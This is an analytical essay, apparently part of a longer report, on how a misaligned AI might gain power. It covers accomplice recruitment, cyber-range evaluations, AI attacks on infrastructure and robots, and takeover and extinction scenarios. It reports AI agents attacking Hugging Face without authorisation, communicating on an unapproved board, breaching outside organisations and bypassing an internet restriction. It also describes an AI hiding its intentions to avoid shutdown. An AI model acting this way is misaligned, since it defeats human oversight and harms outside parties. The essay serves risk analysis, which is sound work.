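Researchers have mostly tested a different kind of personal tailoring. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points to its effect, though some smaller studies have found larger gains. In those experiments, the model tailored its arguments to people the researchers had chosen at random. A system looking for an accomplice could choose whom to approach, for example someone with large debts or a grudge against their employer.

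The case of Aldrich Ames shows how much one such person can do. Ames, a CIA officer who was in debt, approached the Soviet embassy himself. He began selling the names of the CIA's Soviet informants in 1985 and received about $2.5 million. His spending, far beyond his salary, helped to give him away, but he was not arrested until 1994.

Organisations often require two people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI had a 5% chance of recruiting each of them, and the chances were independent, it would recruit both on average only once in 400 attempts. The rule protects much less against deception, because a forged order from their superior could fool both people at once.

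## Computer networks, infrastructure and machines

An AI that couldn't recruit a technician might try to operate the equipment itself. Computers now control power stations, water pumps and factory lines, and engineers often monitor this equipment over a network. But an AI that could read a water company's email would still have to do much more to stop its pumps.

### From a network to a machine

Suppose a town's water company has one network for its office staff and another for its pumps. An intruder who wanted to cut off the town's water would have to get through four stages.

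| Stage | What an intruder could do there | What limits further harm |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | See which computers the company has | Passwords, and staff who watch for intruders |
| Data and accounts | Read or delete files, or pose as an employee | A separate network for the pumps |
| Industrial controls | See readings and send commands | Settings that only someone at the pump can change, automatic safety devices, and the need to know how this plant works |
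| Machinery | Stop or damage a pump | Manual valves, stored water, spare parts and repair crews |

Local knowledge matters most with industrial controls. A screen may show that pump 14 is running without showing whether it supplies a hospital or is a spare. The engineers know, but an outsider would have to infer this from records that may be years out of date.

Repair crews can quickly restore services cut off by a cyberattack. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to operate the substations by hand and restored power within about six hours. A company that had replaced its crews with automation would probably have taken longer.

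Separate networks do not always protect the public. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution, although there was no evidence that the criminals had reached its controls. Separation is also often incomplete. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in its 2026 annual report about old energy systems that were not originally meant to connect to the internet.

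### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also ran the replication tests, measures how well models can attack a company's network. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anybody. A complete attack on one of them, a corporate network called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

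AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results, including some for a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The simulated attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

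| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 failed on Cooling Tower and gives an earlier count of 2 out of 10 on The Last Ones. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between three completions and six.

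Kimi K3's single success matters because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and Moonshot cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

These ranges are easier than a defended target. AISI placed the models inside the network at the start, so they didn't have to break in. Nobody was watching for intruders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. A real security team might have cut a model off after a few steps. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

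AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

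GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a 75% success rate would complete 12 runs in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is probably higher than that. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

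Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to respond. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI considers the results a lower bound, since a larger budget or a human partner might improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

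Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

The protection that good defences offer against a hostile system depends on the system's plan. A system that wanted money or spare computing power could search for the weakest network, but one that needed a particular power company's controls would have to get past that company's defences. The most difficult targets may still be out of reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges with real software and hardware, the model had a 39% success rate at the Hard level, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the Elite level.

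### Industrial equipment

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen tested frontier models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. The laboratory stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The firm told the models where the network's boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last test one took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control system in just over 16 minutes.

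Local protections helped somewhat, but the models often found another way. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and an equipment setting once prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, but they did in one run what used to take several specialists days. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its staff had to approve any physical action before the models could take it.

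Producing a workable plan is much easier than carrying out a successful attack. The security firm Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. In a real attack on a Mexican water utility, the attackers used Claude to look for a way to the controls but did not reach them.

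In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

The NCSC expects that to change. In November 2026 it told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and named China as the country best placed to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. In that case a state would be using AI as a tool, and people would choose the target and could supply the local knowledge. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that human operators may still be useful in attacks that cross from computers to physical equipment. Booz Allen's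 results suggest that the human advantage is shrinking.

### Attacks that nobody authorised

Models in AISI's ranges attacked networks that people told them to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, without anyone's authorisation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. METR investigated and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

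Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run.

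These incidents depended on the agents' skill, but also on the computing power and work the companies had given them, and on gaps in their isolation that let them reach the outside world. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy with the internet off, so it could not use its skill to harm anyone outside. A company that relies on isolation therefore has to find every gap before its agents do.

The incidents are weak evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how OpenAI's test scored them. But an agent with an ordinary goal, such as doing well on a test, may attack outsiders if an attack seems useful and possible. The number of agents that took part also somewhat supports Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of a system would cooperate, although about 500 did not take part.

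Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. The Hugging Face attack lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until more than a week after it began.

### Robots and laboratories

A system that took over a water company's computers could use only the machines the company already had, but robots could give it a more flexible way to act. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI or a person who uses one. The paper calls this an insider threat because the robots would already be in people's homes and workplaces. In its worst scenarios, a state or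 a misaligned AI uses robots across the United States to damage infrastructure and block emergency services.

The most dangerous robot would move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an advanced AI. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do little harm by comparison. Relying on robots could also slow the recovery from an attack. If robots had taken over much of the repair work and nobody trusted them after the attack, there might be too few trained people to restore essential services.

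Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. They also suggest allowing software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, which would make it harder to hijack a whole fleet remotely. But they think most restrictions would have an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of robots, and malicious builders could ignore a ban.

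Most robots today are far less versatile. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, most of which repeat a narrow range of movements in one place. Self-driving cars and drones move around but cannot repair a pump. In 2025, Vermeer and colleagues thought someone might plausibly build a generally capable robot in the near future, though many technical problems remained.

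Automated laboratories let an AI test its ideas with less human labor. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out standard chemical reactions. People made none of the decisions but still had to carry the sample plates between machines. Even a more automated laboratory needs staff to supply materials and repair equipment, and they can refuse a suspicious order.

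### Electricity, chips and maintenance

The computers that run an AI also need human labour. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, and attributed most of them to hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to make a major intervention only three times. But software can only work around a broken chip, and a person eventually has to replace it.

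If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. A system with plenty of chips could therefore survive for some time without new ones. Making replacements would be much harder, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers.

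Electricity would be a more urgent problem. Data centres usually store enough fuel to run their back-up generators for a few days at most. Solar panels and batteries could keep a smaller system going for longer, but a large data centre needs a working grid, which depends on people to supply fuel, repair lines and replace transformers.

This dependence gives a hostile system a strong reason not to kill the people it needs. A separate RAND report that Vermeer co-wrote lists the ability to survive without human maintenance among the conditions for an AI to cause extinction. Needing human maintenance is a much weaker obstacle to taking control. Workers would keep the grid running for their own families and neighbours, and the system could use the same electricity without anyone agreeing to help it. It could also pay or deceive technicians, or wait until robots could do their work. A system whose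 goal did not require it to survive would have no reason to care about maintenance.

### From misalignment to large-scale damage

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that accounts of loss of control show that a catastrophe is conceivable but do not explain how a misaligned goal would lead to large-scale damage. They criticise Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Bengio and colleagues, among others.

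The complaint is partly fair, because Bostrom's list of superpowers and the Ur-argument both have gaps. But Dubber and Lazar also criticise Kulveit and his colleagues, who explain their mechanism in detail, though it involves no attack. Karnofsky likewise explains how copies of an AI could multiply and acquire money, although he assumes much of the cooperation they would need.

An AI system's means of causing a catastrophe are one of the things in dispute, and people who want to prevent one need to know what to protect. A common reply is that nobody can predict exactly how a more intelligent opponent will win, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But the program starts with a full set of pieces, and an AI system may not have the equivalent.

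Dubber and Lazar offer a mechanism of their own, which has five steps:

1. States build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these is a way to put pressure on other countries.
2. Competition leads states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.
3. An agent escapes during development, or its operators lose control of it after deployment.
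4. It spreads copies across computers in many countries, and these replace any that defenders remove.
5. The copies attack infrastructure, and defenders cannot be sure that they have found them all.

The agent doesn't need to be superintelligent or to have developed a desire for power, because its designers gave it the harmful purpose. Dubber and Lazar think software is more dangerous here than an autonomous tank or drone, which would soon run out of fuel or ammunition.

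They found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed such an agent, and considered running a complete operation alone the least developed of the abilities it would need. Zero Energy has since made that obstacle look much smaller, at least against simulated networks. There is less evidence that copies could spread and survive. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running one large model across distant computers is slow. They answer the objection that defenders would notice such large files moving by pointing out that several companies failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time.

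An AI agent needs electricity to run, so if it caused a long blackout, it would also shut down many of its own copies in the area. This would limit the agent but not necessarily stop it, because copies in other countries could keep running.

Dubber and Lazar point out that two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017, although neither could adapt to what it found. This is good evidence that software can do enormous harm beyond its intended targets, but weaker evidence that the harm would last. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, rebuilt its network in about ten days. An agent that kept coming back could make recovery much harder, but Dubber and Lazar say little about how repeated disruption would lead to a permanent loss of human control. They define a catastrophe by enormous losses, which is a much lower threshold.

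They doubt that a ban would work, because countries would have difficulty verifying it and code spreads easily. Their other proposals include better detection, separate networks, paper records and manual controls. Manual controls would help whether the attacker was a misaligned AI, a faulty weapon or a foreign government, as long as utilities still employed people who knew how to use them.

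## How much power a catastrophe would take

WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, but the companies they hit recovered. An AI system would need far more power to do harm that humanity could never recover from. The amount of power depends on the outcome, and people who warn of catastrophe have different outcomes in mind. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The estimates of the probability of doom that Axios collects, such as 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Amodei, may therefore refer to different events. Hinton says that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

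### Four outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki separate disasters that humanity could recover from and three outcomes that would be permanent.

| Outcome | What happens | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Severe but recoverable disaster | Very many people may die, but the survivors can rebuild and still decide their own future. | An attack that gets past the defences once |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it. | Enough control to defeat every later attempt to reverse it |
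| Irreversible collapse | People survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. | Damage that also destroys the means of recovery |
| Extinction | Everyone dies. | A way to reach every surviving group |

Recoverable disasters have happened many times without AI. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century, and Europe recovered.

The permanent outcomes differ from other disasters in more than size. An attack has to succeed only once, but an AI trying to rule would have to stay in control, so it might be able to kill millions of people and still have no prospect of governing the rest. Disempowerment could happen without an attack or any deaths if people gradually delegated control to AI systems.

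Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from an accident to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI could black out a continent, for example, would not show that it could stop people from ever restoring the electricity.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on what everybody else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that could have secured world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also take much more power than destroying it, because a ruler may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

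The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. People still argue about whether the United States could have used this monopoly to dominate the world, which it never tried to do. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and army. A lead like this may last only a few years, and it is dangerous only if its holder is willing to use it.

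Bostrom describes how an AI might gain and use such an advantage. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, divides the scenario into four stages:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly good at helping to improve itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of this work, its intelligence grows explosively, and it may gain any of the six superpowers that it lacked.
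3. **Covert preparation.** It makes a long-term plan, hides its intentions so that nobody shuts it down, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. **Overt implementation.** It has become so powerful that it no longer needs to hide, and it carries out the plan openly.

The second stage does not match current evidence, since AI-driven research is not yet self-sustaining. In the third, a system would meet most of the practical obstacles, such as identity checks, witnesses who go to the police and machines that it doesn't know how to operate. If it overcame them all, the fourth stage would follow fairly easily, because Bostrom says an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In *Superintelligence*, he also limits his conclusion to a system that has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures set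 up in advance.

### Sotala's lesser advantage

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a *major strategic advantage* as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. This threshold is low compared with extinction. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

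An AI could have a major strategic advantage without being superintelligent. It might need only what Sotala calls a "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be at this depends on the defences it faced, so a country that could detect and treat new diseases quickly would be harder to attack. New technology can also reduce the power an attacker needs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines tools that would let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions of people. At the extreme, a person authorised to launch a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without any unusual ability.

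Sotala also explains why an AI might act before it had a decisive advantage. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of success if it acts today. Preparing for another year would raise that to 60%, but there is a 95% chance that a rival AI would act first and ruin its plan. Waiting gives it only a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.60), so it does better to act at once. An AI might also have a more modest aim than taking over the world, such as escaping its developers' control so that it could defend itself against stronger systems.

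In one of his scenarios, many weak systems reason this way, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In another, Google becomes the world's dominant power by following the advice of an AI strategist that also secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The strategist never has to escape, because its advice works and nobody wants to go against it.

A premature attack would be more likely to fail and would warn people about the danger. But Sotala points out that a disaster could weaken the institutions needed to respond to the next one. Whether an early failure made humanity safer would therefore depend on how much damage it did and whether governments could still cooperate afterwards.

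### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, examines human extinction, the most demanding outcome. Vermeer explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors.

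Nuclear war was the first of their three scenarios. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false information or sensor readings, or it might take control of weapons without permission. But even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteorite that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

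Engineered diseases were more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave one in 10,000 alive:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 people.

Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but the pathogens would kill only the people they reached.

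| Share of people infected | Survivors if 99.99% of those infected die |
|---|---|
| 100% | 820,000 |
| 99.9% | 9 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 95% | 410 million |

If even one person in 100 avoided infection, making the disease deadlier would hardly change the number of survivors. Communities would isolate themselves once they knew about the pandemic, so an AI would need human help or capable robots to find and kill them in some other way. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

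In the third scenario, an AI secretly arranges the production of gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this a true extinction threat that might disprove the team's hypothesis, but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

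Hiding production on this scale would be very hard. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported from air samples that global emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The 300 million tonnes of gas in this plot would be more than 20,000 times that increase. If the gas were stored, air samples might not reveal it until some leaked, but the plotters would still have to hide the factories and tanks.

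In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The fourth matters because the first attack would leave survivors. Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would have to keep running long enough to find them, after the people who maintained its power supply had died or fled. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely challenging to cause, and that an AI without all four would fail. But he thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

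Combining methods would ease some of these requirements. The Sociable quotes an example from the report in which a pathogen would not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons struck the remaining population centres. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Critics ask why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible, because checking three methods cannot rule out a fourth. But it does not make extinction likely. An unknown weapon would also have to reach isolated groups of people, so the arithmetic about survivors still applies.

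The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective is also open to doubt. People have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by clearing the forests where those species lived. Bostrom imagines that humanity might die out because an AI covered the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computers. The RAND team could reply that an AI would need enormous power before it could build on that scale, and that people would resist, but this reply fails if people have already lost the power to resist.

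### Could disempowerment come first?

The most important criticism of the study is that an AI that wanted to kill everyone could take control first, then use any method over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill most of the people they defeat. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, it killed roughly one in 9,000 Dutch people, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day.

An AI in control could meet RAND's requirements much more easily. It would already command the physical systems. It would have less need to hide, because people who discovered its plans could do little about them. It could keep human maintainers at work for decades while it built robots to replace them. The only requirement left would be the objective, or enough indifference to human life that the AI would take the land and energy people need.

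The criticism shows that the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is a poor measure of the danger, but not that taking control is easy. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that already had troops, tanks and aircraft in the country and could bomb another city the next day. An AI would need comparable force, whether from robots, weapons or people willing to enforce its orders. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. Permanent control would require that no outside power could reverse it.

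Disempowerment would not necessarily lead to extinction. An AI would have less reason to attack people who could no longer threaten it. But their survival would depend on the AI's goals, and they would be unable to change those goals or bargain with it. Many people would consider that a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### What would resist a powerful system

Other AI systems could provide the strongest resistance, because they might match an attacker's speed and knowledge. Bostrom acknowledges this by making an exception for intellectual peers. But rival systems would protect people only if they had a reason to. Two misaligned systems might agree to divide what they could take, or fight each other with little concern for the people caught between them. Sotala argues that rivalry also gives each system a reason to attack early. Human-controlled AI would be a better defence if its owners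 could trust it and its abilities were close enough to the attacker's.

States have armies, nuclear weapons and authority over power stations and data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that analysts disagree about whether one state could use superintelligence to overcome another's defences. Some fear that it could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every missile the enemy fired. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures, and others think that spies would soon steal the technology behind any lead.

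Having many targets favours the defender. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten hidden submarines, it would have only about a 35% chance of destroying all ten. A single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. However, a breakthrough that made one submarine visible might reveal them all, so the chances may not be independent. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of such a breakthrough could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

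Nuclear retaliation would be much less useful against an AI acting for itself. Such an AI would have no cities to protect, and its copies might be running in data centres across many countries, including the one under attack. Governments could do more by cutting off electricity and network connections or seizing computers, but they would need to act together to reach all the copies.

Dispersed populations protect humanity better against extinction than against disempowerment. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, refuse contact with outsiders, so they might escape a pandemic that killed nearly everyone else. But they have almost no influence over the rest of the world. Humanity could survive for thousands of years in scattered communities like theirs while an AI controlled everything beyond them.

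The ability to recover matters most after a disaster. If 820,000 people survived and their number grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.2 billion after about 930 years. This is optimistic. If the survivors were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have about 165 square kilometres, so they would need to live in clusters to have children and share skills. They might also have lost the knowledge needed to run a power station or make medicines. Above all, a natural disaster eventually ends, whereas an AI that was still operating could attack the survivors whenever they began to rebuild. Stores of food, printed manuals and tools that work without a network would help in either case, but they would not be enough against an AI that could find and destroy them.

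### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines what would explain humanity's survival. It sets out an argument for catastrophe with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
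|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. | AI keeps improving, and many talented people and a lot of money are working on it. |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI so powerful. | Everyone has to agree, though each developer and country would gain by continuing. |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity. | People and AI may compete for scarce resources, and AI systems may resist people's plans to control them. |
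| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. | The more powerful the systems are, the more reliable the safeguards must be. |

In the plateau stories, AI never gains the power to cause a catastrophe, while in the other two it gains that power but the catastrophe is still prevented. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes every story harder to believe. A lack of training data might delay progress for decades, but is unlikely to delay it for millennia. Even a very small annual risk of oversight failing would add up over that time, unless the risk kept falling.

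A ban would also have to last, and its scope would be hard to settle. Governments could allow current systems but forbid anything as capable as a person, though that line would be hard to define exactly. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would mean giving up far more. Cappelen and colleagues think that monitoring the specialised chips used for training could help enforce a ban, because the chips are scarce and very difficult to make.

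They use the four stories to estimate the probability of destruction, asking how likely each safeguard is to fail if the earlier ones already have. With a 50% chance of failure at each, the probability of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. But failures may share a cause. A race that prevented a ban might also lead companies to rush their safety work. If this raised the last two chances of failure to 80%, the probability of destruction would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16%.

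Cappelen and colleagues conclude that someone who sees no significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. Whether they are right depends on which risks count as significant. A person who gave each safeguard an 80% chance of working, even after the earlier ones had failed, would put the probability of destruction at 0.16%, or about one in 600. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether 80% is unreasonable. The approach also puts the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to survive. That is fair to those who dismiss the danger without giving a reason, but people who expect destruction should also explain why, including how an AI would overcome states, rivals and distance.

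Their definition of survival also affects the numbers. It rules out extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI held political control but left people a good deal of personal freedom. The chance of permanent disempowerment could therefore be higher than the chance of destruction as they define it.

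The four stories leave little room for an AI that is much more intelligent than people but never gains the means to destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues define an "extremely powerful" system as one with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so an AI that could design a deadly weapon but had nobody to build it would not clearly qualify. No scientific barrier would have limited its intelligence, and no government would have banned it. People could still be safe from it, but only as long as it had no factory, robots or helpers.
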